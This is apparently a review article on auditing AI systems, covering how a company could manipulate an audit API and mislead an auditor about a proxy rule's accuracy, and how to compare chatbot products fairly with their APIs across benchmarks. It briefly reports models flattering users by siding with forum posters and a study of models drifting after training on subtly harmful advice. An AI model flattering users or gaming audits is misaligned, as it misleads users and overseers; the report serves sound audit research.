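*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* tested the model on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants with predictions of whether they would reoffend. Both experiments are simulations in which the researchers built the manipulated API themselves, so they knew that its answers were manipulated and that the trusted source's were not. The experiments can test the method's arithmetic, but they cannot show whether companies cheat in this way or how reliable a real trusted source would be.

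The paper's figure for detection power, the probability that a test flags a real manipulation, also doesn't match the formula above. For 127 checks with the 94.2% rule and γ at 0.32, the paper reports 70%, but the formula gives practically 100% because a company that averages 43 inconsistencies will almost never produce 12 or fewer.

One possible explanation is that γ applies to only some of the answers. The company has no reason to alter its answers about men, or about women it already accepts. It alters 32% of its refusals of women, so the altered share of answers is much smaller if the auditor checks a mixture of people. The following table applies the formula to different mixtures, using the earlier acceptance rates of 50% for men and 12% for women and an alarm at 13 or more inconsistencies.

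| Whose records the auditor checks | Share of checked answers altered | Expected inconsistencies in 127 checks | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only women the live system refused | 32% | 43 | Nearly 100% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 14% | 23 | 99.5% |
| One-third women | 9% | 18 | 92% |
| 23% women | 6% | 14 | About 70% |

This explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so a random sample from the dataset should give a power of about 92%. A stricter test, which accused only 1% of honest companies, would reduce that to about 80%. With the original threshold, power would fall to 70% only if about one check in five fell on a refused woman, rather than the roughly three in ten expected in a random sample. Something else in the simulation may have made detection harder. Until somebody reproduces the figure, an auditor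 would be unwise to count on a power near 100% from 127 checks.

The table suggests an easy improvement. The trusted records show which women the live system refused, and the alterations must be among those cases, so the auditor can concentrate its checks there. It should hide those cases among many other queries, because if the company knew which ones the auditor could check, it could leave those unaltered.

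Concentrating the checks on one group can lead to false accusations, though, because a rule can be less accurate for that group than for the whole population. Suppose the name rule is right for 98.8% of men and 85% of women. In a population that is one-third women, its overall accuracy is still 94.2%. But if the auditor checks 127 women, an honest company will produce about 19 inconsistencies, and an auditor using a threshold of 12 will wrongly condemn it about 95% of the time. The auditor therefore has to measure the rule's accuracy on the same kind of people it will check.

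The auditor also has to measure how often they predict the company's decision correctly, which is not the same as how often they guess an applicant's sex correctly. Many applicants would get the same decision whichever sex the company had on file, so a wrong guess about sex need not produce a wrong prediction. An auditor who assumes the two rates are equal may expect too many inconsistencies from an honest company and set the threshold too high.

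### Who should measure the rule's accuracy?

The whole test depends on p, and a company that wants to cheat benefits if the auditor thinks the rule is worse than it is. The auditor therefore has reason to doubt the company's account of how the two sources relate, even though the company knows what its API returns, what its product does and why they might differ. The same doubt applies if the company supplies matched records from both systems and lets the auditor calculate p.

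Suppose the true accuracy is 94.2% and the company persuades the auditor that it is 80%. The auditor now expects about 25 inconsistencies in 127 checks from an honest company, and sets the threshold at about 33. A company that has altered 14% of the checked answers will produce about 23. The auditor would catch it 99.5% of the time with the correct threshold, but now its count is slightly lower than the auditor expects from an honest company.

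In general, if the company gets the auditor to believe a lower accuracy p′, it can alter a share

(p − p′) / (2p − 1)

of the checked answers and still produce exactly as many inconsistencies as the auditor expects. In this example the share is 0.142/0.884, or about 16%. The company need not invent anything implausible to achieve this. It could say that its records are messy, that many customers use nicknames or that its two databases update at different times, and all of these might be partly true.

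A company that knows the auditor's standard can choose its answers to meet it, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed for audits that use prior knowledge. A company that supplies p also helps set that standard.

The auditor therefore needs to estimate p from evidence the company does not control. For a rule based on first names, it could use public statistics on names or ask volunteers for their names and sex. Estimating p is harder for a rule that predicts decisions, because the auditor has to know what an honest API would have returned, and the only API may be the one under suspicion. The auditor might be able to use matched records from before the company had a reason to cheat, but only if neither system has changed much since.

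An independent estimate can still be wrong, which can lead an auditor to accuse an honest company. If the auditor believes the rule is 96% accurate when it is 94.2% accurate, it will expect only five inconsistencies and raise the alarm at ten. An honest company will reach ten about 20% of the time, compared with a false accusation rate of 3% when the estimate of p is correct. A company under investigation should be free to challenge the auditor's estimate, as long as its own figures do not simply replace it.

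A few honest companies will fail the test even when p is accurate, so a failed test is a better reason to investigate a company than to punish it.

### How to divide a limited number of queries

Cost, time or restrictions on automated access usually limit how many queries an auditor can make. The auditor can measure fairness quickly through the audit API, but checking an answer also requires at least one record from the trusted source, so every check leaves fewer queries for measuring fairness.

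The loss is smaller than it first appears, since the API's answer in a checked case also counts towards the fairness measure. Suppose the auditor has 400 queries and each check uses two of them, one for each source. If it makes c checks, it ends up with 400 − c answers from the API. For a single acceptance rate, the usual 95% margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / number of API answers)

The table below shows what happens when the auditor checks equal numbers of men and women with the 94.2% rule and the company has altered 14% of the answers. The threshold in each row keeps false accusations below 5%.

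| Checks | API answers | Margin of error | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 5.0 points | 51% |
| 50 | 350 | 5.2 points | 83% |
| 127 | 273 | 5.9 points | 99.5% |
| 200 | 200 | 6.9 points | Over 99.9% |

The first hundred or so checks make it much harder for the company to cheat, while making the fairness measure only slightly less precise. Further checks barely improve the auditor's ability to detect cheating, and they continue to reduce the precision of the fairness measure. More checks would be justified if the company had altered fewer answers, but the auditor does not know γ in advance. The auditor can instead choose the smallest manipulation it would consider serious and calculate how many checks it needs to catch it.

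The best split between API queries and checks changes when each check takes many queries. On the simulated video platform, confirming one creator's earnings could require all of that creator's videos. The 2023 paper gave its regulator about 200 queries and looked for the best ways to divide them between querying the API alone and running checks. In one of these divisions, 46% of the queries went to the API alone. The regulator then had a margin of error of 10 percentage points and caught the platform 96% of the time.

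That 96% is difficult to reconcile with the number of queries a full check needs. According to the paper, 200 queries were 0.25% of all the queries the regulator could have made, which implies about 79 videos per creator. The 108 queries left for checks would then cover only one full check, and the platform had altered the earnings of only one creator in fifteen. The regulator could do much better by checking a single video from each of many creators, since a video that pays $0.10 per view contradicts an API that implies $0.01. The 96% may reflect a shortcut like this, but it is not a reliable guide to what full checks can achieve.

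### What if the company fails the honesty test?

Once the auditor has good reason to think that the API's answers are manipulated, it can no longer use them to measure fairness. It can use the trusted source instead, with the consistency proxy filling in what is missing. The 2023 paper tested this on Adult with the 69.1% name rule. The true disparate impact was 0.252, and the estimate from the public service's decisions, with each person's sex guessed from their name, was 0.360. The estimate was 43% too high, but both figures are far below the 0.8 threshold, so the verdict was the same.

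A less extreme case could go the other way. Wrong guesses put some men in the women's group and some women in the men's, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If a system has a true ratio of 0.75 and receives equal numbers of applications from men and women, a rule that is wrong about 31% of each group makes the ratio appear to be 0.90. The discriminatory company then passes, even though the auditor never used its API. With the 94.2%-accurate rule, the ratio appears to be 0.78, and the company fails.

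## How is a fair comparison between an API and a chatbot carried out?

A fair comparison sends the same requests to an API and a chatbot and keeps everything else the same, except the differences the auditor wants to study. If the two tests also differ in date, account or grading, those differences can create a gap in the results that has nothing to do with whether the API or the chatbot was used. Some disagreement will remain even after a careful setup, so the auditor also has to measure how often each gives different results when the same request is repeated.

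### As deployed or with matched settings?

The auditor first has to decide which question to answer. If the question is whether results from the API hold for people who use the chatbot, the auditor leaves each route as its users would find it. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) took this approach with ChatGPT in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They wrote no system prompt for the API, kept its default temperature and did not try to make the two routes behave alike. They controlled only web search, which they tested on and off through each route.

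To find out why the routes differ, the auditor matches as many settings as possible and then changes one at a time.

Comparing the API and the chatbot at their default settings can give a very different result from comparing them at matched settings. Suppose the chatbot searches the web by default, the API does not, and the chatbot scores 12 points lower. With search off on both, the gap shrinks to 2 points. The 12-point gap reflects what users get. The drop to 2 points suggests that search causes most of that gap, but few people may use the chatbot with search off. An auditor who reported only the 2-point gap would wrongly reassure users, and one who reported only the 12-point gap might wrongly blame the model.

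Even an as-deployed audit should control anything that is an accident of the test, such as running the two halves on different days.

### Setting up the two routes

The auditor starts by choosing the API model closest to the one in the product, because a poor match makes a difference between models look like a difference between the API and the chatbot. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) compared GPT-5.3-chat, tested through an API, with a free ChatGPT account that used a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and the stronger GPT-5.5 the rest. The audit found a gap but could not tell whether the product's safeguards or the different models had caused it. It also reached the API through a broker, which may pass requests to another company's servers. An auditor can avoid this by calling the provider directly, and can at least detect a model mismatch by recording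 which model the chatbot reports using, if it reports one.

In a matched design, the auditor turns off memory, custom instructions and tools on both routes, or supplies equivalents through the API. Otherwise a remembered fact or a web search could explain any gap between the outputs. Some products do not allow this. Wang and colleagues could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search. This kept the prompts identical but did not guarantee that Gemini would comply, so their statement that tools cannot have contributed to the gap is too strong for Gemini.

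The API and the chatbot should also use the same amount of reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One model could reason before answering, and when it did so it behaved as if all the advice had been correct, even when three-quarters was harmful, but with reasoning off its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An auditor who compared a chatbot that reasons with an API that does not could mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of the access route.

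*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers vary less, because this can change the average score as well as the noise. A model that hedges on a question in three runs out of ten at its normal temperature may never hedge at zero. If only the API were set to zero, the chatbot would then seem to hedge more than the API even if both ran the same model.

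All the chatbot accounts should have the same subscription and connect from the same place as the API requests, because providers may give paying customers different models and search results can depend on location. Even similar accounts can produce different scores. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 200 questions through three matching accounts, two scored about 94% and one about 91%. The difference was not statistically significant, but auditors who relied on one account could easily mistake three points for a difference between the API and the chatbot. Wang and colleagues rotated their main runs among several accounts.

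The auditor opens a new conversation for every request. Otherwise the chatbot's fiftieth answer could depend on the previous forty-nine, while the API starts afresh each time. Wang and colleagues write in their description of the method that every question got a new chat, but in an appendix they write that 200 questions about social bias shared a session and its history. A separate test with new conversations gave nearly the same scores (for example, 83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5), so the discrepancy probably matters little.

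The API and the chatbot must receive identical prompts, including the layout, or the effect of a changed prompt could be mistaken for a difference between the two. Copying and pasting does not always keep the prompts identical. One chatbot turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues had their software enter the text another way.

Finally, the two requests should be sent at the same time so that no model update falls between them. Wang and colleagues' software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. Pu and colleagues, who copied ChatGPT's answers by hand, collected their main data between 1 and 22 April 2026, after one announced update and before the release of the next model family. This timing avoided announced changes, but the model could still have changed without notice during that period.

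### Cleaning and grading the answers

The way researchers copy an answer can create a false difference between the chatbot and the API. ChatGPT's copy button left out a short preamble that GPT-5.4 displayed before its final answer, so Pu and colleagues selected the whole text by hand. ChatGPT's answers averaged 451 words with the preamble and 380 without it, compared with 425 through the API. Using the copy button would therefore have made ChatGPT's answers look shorter than the API's instead of longer.

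The auditor then removes headings, bold type, citation buttons and labels such as "Claude responded:" from the answers. This stops graders from rewarding an attractive layout or working out which route produced an answer. An auditor who wants to study formatting should measure it before removing it. The cleaned answers from both routes go to the same graders in random order, with the same marking rule.

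A fair comparison needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose an API answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. The chatbot also gets 80 right but refuses 10 of the questions that the API got wrong. If the auditor leaves refusals out, the chatbot scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, and appears more accurate even though it got no more questions right. Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of accuracy but reported them separately, so readers can see both.

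People can judge subtle answers, but they are slow and may disagree, so at least two should grade a shared sample. A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes its own mistakes. Steel and colleagues chose judge models from a company outside their audit so that no product graded its own answers, and had people review the transcripts. Using an outside judge matters less when the model only has to identify which letter an answer gives.

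Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out if they are the same on both sides. This is a good reason to use one judge for both routes, but the errors may differ if the answers differ in style. Suppose both routes are right 90% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the API's correct answers and 6% of the chatbot's, which are longer. The measured scores are then 88.2% and 84.6%, and the 3.6-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

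To detect mistakes by an automated judge, people need to check a random sample of answers from both the API and the chatbot, including answers the judge accepted. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 results and agreed with their automated judge on 98.7%. For most of their tests, however, they reviewed only answers that the judge had marked wrong or could not read, so their check was much less able to find wrong answers that it had marked right.

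### Is the difference larger than the noise?

A difference between routes counts only if it exceeds within-source variation. In this invented example, an auditor sends 200 yes-or-no questions through each route three times and compares the answers in pairs:

| Pair of runs | Share of questions on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Two API runs | 5% |
| Two interface runs | 7% |
| One API run and one interface run | 10% |

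The API and the chatbot give different answers to the same question on 10% of questions. But when a question is repeated on the same system, the answer changes on 6% of questions on average, so only the remaining 4 percentage points are evidence of a difference between the two.

The average is the right baseline for a mathematical reason. For a single question, let p be the probability that the API says yes and q the probability that the chatbot does. The chances of disagreement are:

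Two API runs: 2p(1 − p)

Two interface runs: 2q(1 − q)

One of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², which is zero if the routes are equally likely to say yes and positive otherwise. An excess of 4 points could come from 8 of 200 questions switching from always yes to always no, or from smaller changes to more questions.

Using the noisier route as the baseline can hide a real difference, even though it looks more cautious. Suppose the API never says yes to a question and the chatbot says yes 30% of the time. Two API runs never disagree, two chatbot runs disagree 42% of the time, and an API run and a chatbot run disagree 30% of the time. The disagreement between routes is therefore below the chatbot's baseline of 42%, which hides the difference, but above the 21% average of the two routes' baselines.

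Encarnación and colleagues found a pattern in real data similar to the one in the invented example. On a set of questions about social bias, with search off, API runs disagreed with each other 8.9% of the time and chatbot runs disagreed with each other 10% of the time, while API runs disagreed with chatbot runs 13% of the time.

The excess can arise by chance, especially in a small test. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error in the invented example would be roughly 3 points, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the routes differ. With 50 questions, the margin would be roughly 6 points, and a 4-point excess would be weak evidence that they differ.

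Counting disagreements can also reveal differences that average scores don't show. If a chatbot gets 10 questions wrong that the API gets right, and gets 10 others right that the API gets wrong, the two have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 questions.

An auditor can check the whole procedure with what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a two-source audit, the auditor could replace the chatbot's answers with a second batch of API answers, then clean and grade them in the same way. If a clear gap appears, something is wrong with the method. When a real comparison finds no gap, the auditor should state, as Kaplan does, how large a difference the test could have missed.

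### How many prompts does the auditor need?

The answer depends on the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. Statisticians often measure the difference between two rates with Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. By convention an h of 0.2 is small. It corresponds roughly to the difference between 60% and 50%, or between 95% and 90%. The auditor also chooses the detection power, usually 80%, and the rate of false alarms, usually 5%. These choices contribute the values 0.84 and 1.96 to the formula. If each route gets a different set of prompts, the number needed is:

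prompts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / h² ≈ 2 × 7.85 / 0.04 ≈ 392

That makes 784 prompts in total. Sending the same prompts through both routes is more efficient, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the two routes' scores, the approximate number is:

prompts = 2 × (1 − r) × 7.85 / h²

With a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs 197 prompts, the same minimum that Encarnación and colleagues calculated for their study. The correlation may well be higher because the API and the chatbot run nearly the same model, and at 0.8 the auditor would need only 79 prompts. With no correlation, pairing does not help and the auditor needs 392.

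Detecting a smaller difference takes more prompts, because halving the effect size h quadruples the number needed. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% with a correlation of 0.5, the auditor would need about 1,470 prompts.

Repeating each prompt reduces noise but cannot replace new prompts. In an example by Miller, the prompts range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. A two-source audit needs at least two runs of each prompt per source to measure the variation within a source. Three runs per source give three pairs of responses to compare within each source and nine pairs across the two.

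Asking 197 prompts three times each does not produce 591 independent results. Results from translations or paraphrases of one question aren't independent either, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates paired comparisons and adjustments for related questions.

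### Correcting for many tests

Audits often compare several chatbots with their APIs on several sets of questions. Wang and colleagues ran 63 such comparisons. Even if the chatbots and APIs never differed, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about three apparent differences, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 96%.

Wang et al. and Encarnación et al. both used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the differences an audit reports, on average. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that difference and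 all those before it.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20. The corrected limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Without the correction, the auditor would also have reported the fourth.

The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including the ones that found nothing. Encarnación and colleagues applied it to their main tests and labelled the rest exploratory. Uncorrected exploratory results can suggest what to study next, but they are weaker evidence of a difference.

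### Practical costs

Collecting answers from an API mostly takes money and a short program, but collecting them from a chatbot takes much more work. Pu and colleagues needed 300 chatbot answers to only 50 questions for their main comparison, because they asked each question three times in two versions of ChatGPT. Copying answers by hand is manageable at that scale and avoids many technical problems, but it is too slow for thousands of prompts.

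Software can do the copying, but it has to work slowly. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit, to reduce the load on providers and avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, asking 197 prompts three times each would take about 12 hours for one chatbot. Their full study collected about 51,000 chatbot answers, which would take six weeks if one process collected them all.

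Measures to avoid bot detection can conflict with the controls that make a comparison fair. Encarnación and colleagues sent batches of chatbot queries through changing residential internet addresses. This made blocking less likely, but it may also have made the queries appear to come from different locations, which matters most when the chatbot searches the web. Some providers' terms also restrict automated use.

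The software breaks easily because it has to find the text box, the model menu and the finished answer on a page that the provider can redesign at any time. Wang and colleagues had to write six separate collection programs for three providers, and they call audits of this kind "brittle". A program that keeps running but misses the last paragraph of each answer is more dangerous than one that stops completely, because the failure is less obvious and the missing text will look like a difference between the API and the chatbot. Wang and colleagues saved every page in full so they could extract the answers again if they found a mistake.

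## Do chatbots score the same through the API as in the product?

Chatbots usually score a little lower in the product than through the API, but the gap varies widely by model and test. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Wang and colleagues compared seven systems from three companies, and Encarnación and colleagues examined one ChatGPT model more closely, with and without web search.

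### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They asked each question five times in the product and five times through the closest API model. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2, which launched on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

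The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics (GSM8K), academic knowledge (MMLU) and common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande). These six contain 28,659 questions, too many to ask a chatbot repeatedly, so the team used 858 that earlier researchers had picked as the most informative. The other three benchmarks tested social bias (BBQ), specialist knowledge (AA-Omniscience) and flattery (AITA).

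In the table below, repeat agreement is the chance that two runs of the same question are either both right or both wrong.

| System | API score | Product score | Gap in points | API repeat agreement | Product repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
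| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Every system scored higher through the API than in the product, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Of the 63 comparisons, 40 significantly favored the API, two significantly favored the product, and 21 showed no significant difference.

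A few very large gaps raise the average. The median gap is only 1.8 points, and leaving out AITA would lower the mean from 3.4 to 2.3 points. AITA uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post is paired with a rewritten version in which the poster is the one at fault, and a model fails the pair if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the product, the largest gap in the study, so it sided with the poster in both versions about twice as often in the product as through the API. The lower score doesn't show that the chatbot judged disputes less accurately, because a model that condemned every poster would get full marks.

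The next largest gaps, both 19 points, were for Gemini 3 Flash Fast on AITA and GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT, on a test where guessing would give 50%. The standard error across the five runs was 4.9 points, so the gap typically varied by about 11 points between runs. A steady weakness in the product would have lowered every run by a similar amount, so a few very bad runs may account for much of this gap.

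ChatGPT's results may also reflect how new its models were. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced that model on 3 March as an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, and the tests began three days later. On the five benchmarks the team ran that week, the product trailed the API by an average of 5.0 points. On the four it ran in May, the product was ahead by an average of 1.7 points. The benchmarks were different, so this could be a coincidence, but early problems after a launch would produce the same pattern. The team found that the hour and the day of the week had almost no effect on scores, but those checks could not detect a change between March and May.

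### Does the product answer less consistently?

Repeat agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the product. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT, where agreement was lower in the product by 5.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 for GPT 5.3 Instant. For the five Claude and Gemini systems, it was lower by about one point on average.

This result overlaps with the accuracy gap, because an occasional error lowers both accuracy and repeat agreement. Suppose a model gets a question right in all five API runs but in only four of five product runs. The one mistake lowers the product's score on that question from 100% to 80%. It also lowers repeat agreement from 100% to 60%, because four of the ten possible pairs of runs now disagree.

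### Do rankings survive the change of route?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a gap matters more if it changes which model comes first. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark twice, once by API score and once by product score. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52. It ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

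On BBQ, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 points in the product. Because 0.7 points is about one question out of 133, it is safer to conclude that Sonnet lost its lead than that Haiku was better.

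Rankings change easily when scores are close together. All seven systems scored between 93% and 97% on MMLU through the API, and with only 96 questions, one extra mistake lowers a score by a full point. AA-Omniscience scores ranged from about 14% to 63%, so gaps of a few points rarely changed a system's rank.

The order by overall score barely changes between the API and the product. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Fast swap second and third place, and the other five systems keep their positions, although GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are nearly tied in the product. A buyer who relied on one benchmark could easily pick a different model depending on whether they tested the API or the product, but one who averaged all nine probably would not. The team used different kinds of subscription for each company, and the study warns against using its data to compare providers directly.

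*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through the API and in the product, and again the ranking differed. The largest difference from human respondents was GPT-6-Luna's on an anxiety test in the product, but GPT-5.5's on a depression test through the API. The API versions also gave less hostile answers, which surprised the researchers because they thought the products might have stronger safety restrictions.

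### Is the gap as large as a model upgrade?

Wang and colleagues write that switching from the API to the product can "degrade performance as much as downgrading a full model version". They base this on results for OpenAI's models. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API, which is close to the 4.5-point gap between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off when both were tested through the API.

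The 4.6 is a signed mean, so a gain on one benchmark cancels a loss on another. The 4.5 is a mean of absolute differences, which ignores whether each change is a gain or a loss. The distinction matters little here because GPT 5.4 Thinking scored lower in the product on all nine benchmarks, so nothing cancelled. Its mean absolute gap, with every benchmark weighted equally, is 5.0 points.

The word "downgrading" is harder to defend. The newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, and its only gain was 14.4 points on AITA. Its average was 1.3 points lower, so going back to the older model would have raised the score. The data support the narrower claim that changing the route moved this model's scores about as much as changing the model did.

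The scores companies publish at launch can also depend on the settings they used. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported several results at a reasoning setting called "xhigh", including one on professional office work. For a test of web browsing, it used ChatGPT's search tool and noted that this could differ slightly from search in the API. Readers who want to know how well the product will work for them therefore need to know which settings were used, as well as whether the test used the API or the product.

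### Can API settings reproduce the product?

Researchers could avoid most of the work of testing chatbots directly if they could make the API behave like the product. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by adding system prompts and then by changing the model's settings.

For five of the seven systems, the researchers found publicly circulating system prompts and placed them before each API question. This reduced repeat agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the product's 94.8%. The API and the product could still behave differently, because they could be changing their answers on different questions.

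The prompts did not close the accuracy gap. According to the study's text, the mean absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. That doesn't match its detailed results, where the 45 listed gaps average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Both sets of averages support the same conclusion, but they obscure large changes in both directions, as the AITA scores show.

| System | API alone | API with system prompt | Product |
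|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |

Adding the prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score close to its product score, made Gemini's overshoot by a wide margin, and moved Claude Opus's further away. The worst failure was GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, where the prompt cut the API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, although the product scored 91.3%.

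The prompts appear to work much better when measured with a signed average, like the one behind the headline gap. The API's average lead over the product for these five systems falls from 3.4 points to about 0.5, because scores that ended up too low cancel scores that remained too high. An auditor could therefore match a product's average score and still be badly wrong about its flattery or its common sense.

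The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, since Anthropic, for example, does not publish every version it uses. The experiment shows that the available prompts cannot reproduce the products, but the prompts they actually use might do better.

The team then varied temperature and top-p, a related setting that limits the model to more likely fragments of text. They tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight sets of tests. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight sets, where GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score varied by 2.2 points.

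These tests were too narrow to rule out settings as a cause. They omitted AITA and WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps, and each setting had only three runs. They also compared different amounts of reasoning without directly testing what happens with it off. The study's separate tables suggest this effect can be large. GPT 5.4 scored 85% to 88% on HellaSwag with reasoning off and 92% to 95% with it on.

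### ChatGPT with and without web search

Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They asked each question three times under each of four conditions, through the API and in ChatGPT, with search on and off. They collected all 4,812 responses within one week.

The search "off" condition differed slightly between the API and ChatGPT. The API had no search tool, while the team left ChatGPT at its default setting, which could have allowed it to search. None of ChatGPT's answers in this condition cited a web source, so it probably searched rarely, if at all.

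The last two columns below give the share of questions on which the three runs did not all choose the same answer.

| Benchmark and search | API accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy | API answers varied | ChatGPT answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

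With search off, ChatGPT scored nearly 3 points lower than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on reduced accuracy in every case, but on SafetyBench the API dropped 7.9 points and ChatGPT only 1.5. As a result, ChatGPT scored higher than the API on SafetyBench, and its answers also became more consistent than the API's. An auditor using SafetyBench would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which was better depending on whether search was on.

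The study overstates one of these differences. It describes ChatGPT's answers on SafetyBench with search off as "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but the scores were 85.9% and 88.5%. The study treats an odds ratio of 0.53 as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if a model gets an easy question right 99% of the time, halving its odds lowers that figure only to 98%.

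The 2.6-point gap is also small in absolute terms, about 16 of the 609 SafetyBench answers each route gave with search off. Across all four conditions, the team could not match 32 SafetyBench responses to an option, so it assigned each one an option at random, as the benchmark's rules require. If most of those responses came from one condition, the random assignments could have changed the gap noticeably.

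On both benchmarks, with search on or off, answers from the API and ChatGPT disagreed with each other about 3 to 4 points more often than repeated runs of the same system did on average. The overall difference in consistency between the two was not statistically significant.

Users would notice the difference in style more than in accuracy. With search off, 39% of the API's SafetyBench responses gave only the chosen option, without an explanation, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's. With search on, the two routes also relied on different sources. For an average question, only 4% of the web pages and 7% of the websites cited by either route were cited by both. The study did not compare this with the overlap between repeated runs of the same route, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation in search results.

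ChatGPT cited sources more often than the API on BBQ (47% of responses against 32%) but less often on SafetyBench (61% against 74%). The whole study had only six refusals, too few to compare. Four came from ChatGPT and two from the API, all on BBQ questions with search off. When the team asked the refused questions again, most got an answer.

### One model, two opposite results

Both studies tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the same API name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat*, that name points to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT", which makes it an unusually good match, though still an approximate one. For other systems, Wang and colleagues had to rely on model names and public documentation. For instance, they matched Gemini's "Fast" option to an API model with its thinking level set to low.

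This model's average gap was similar in both studies, at 2.4 points across the nine benchmarks in the first and about 2.7 points across the two in the second, with search off. But on BBQ, the only benchmark they shared, ChatGPT scored 2.5 points higher than the API in the first study and 2.8 points lower in the second.

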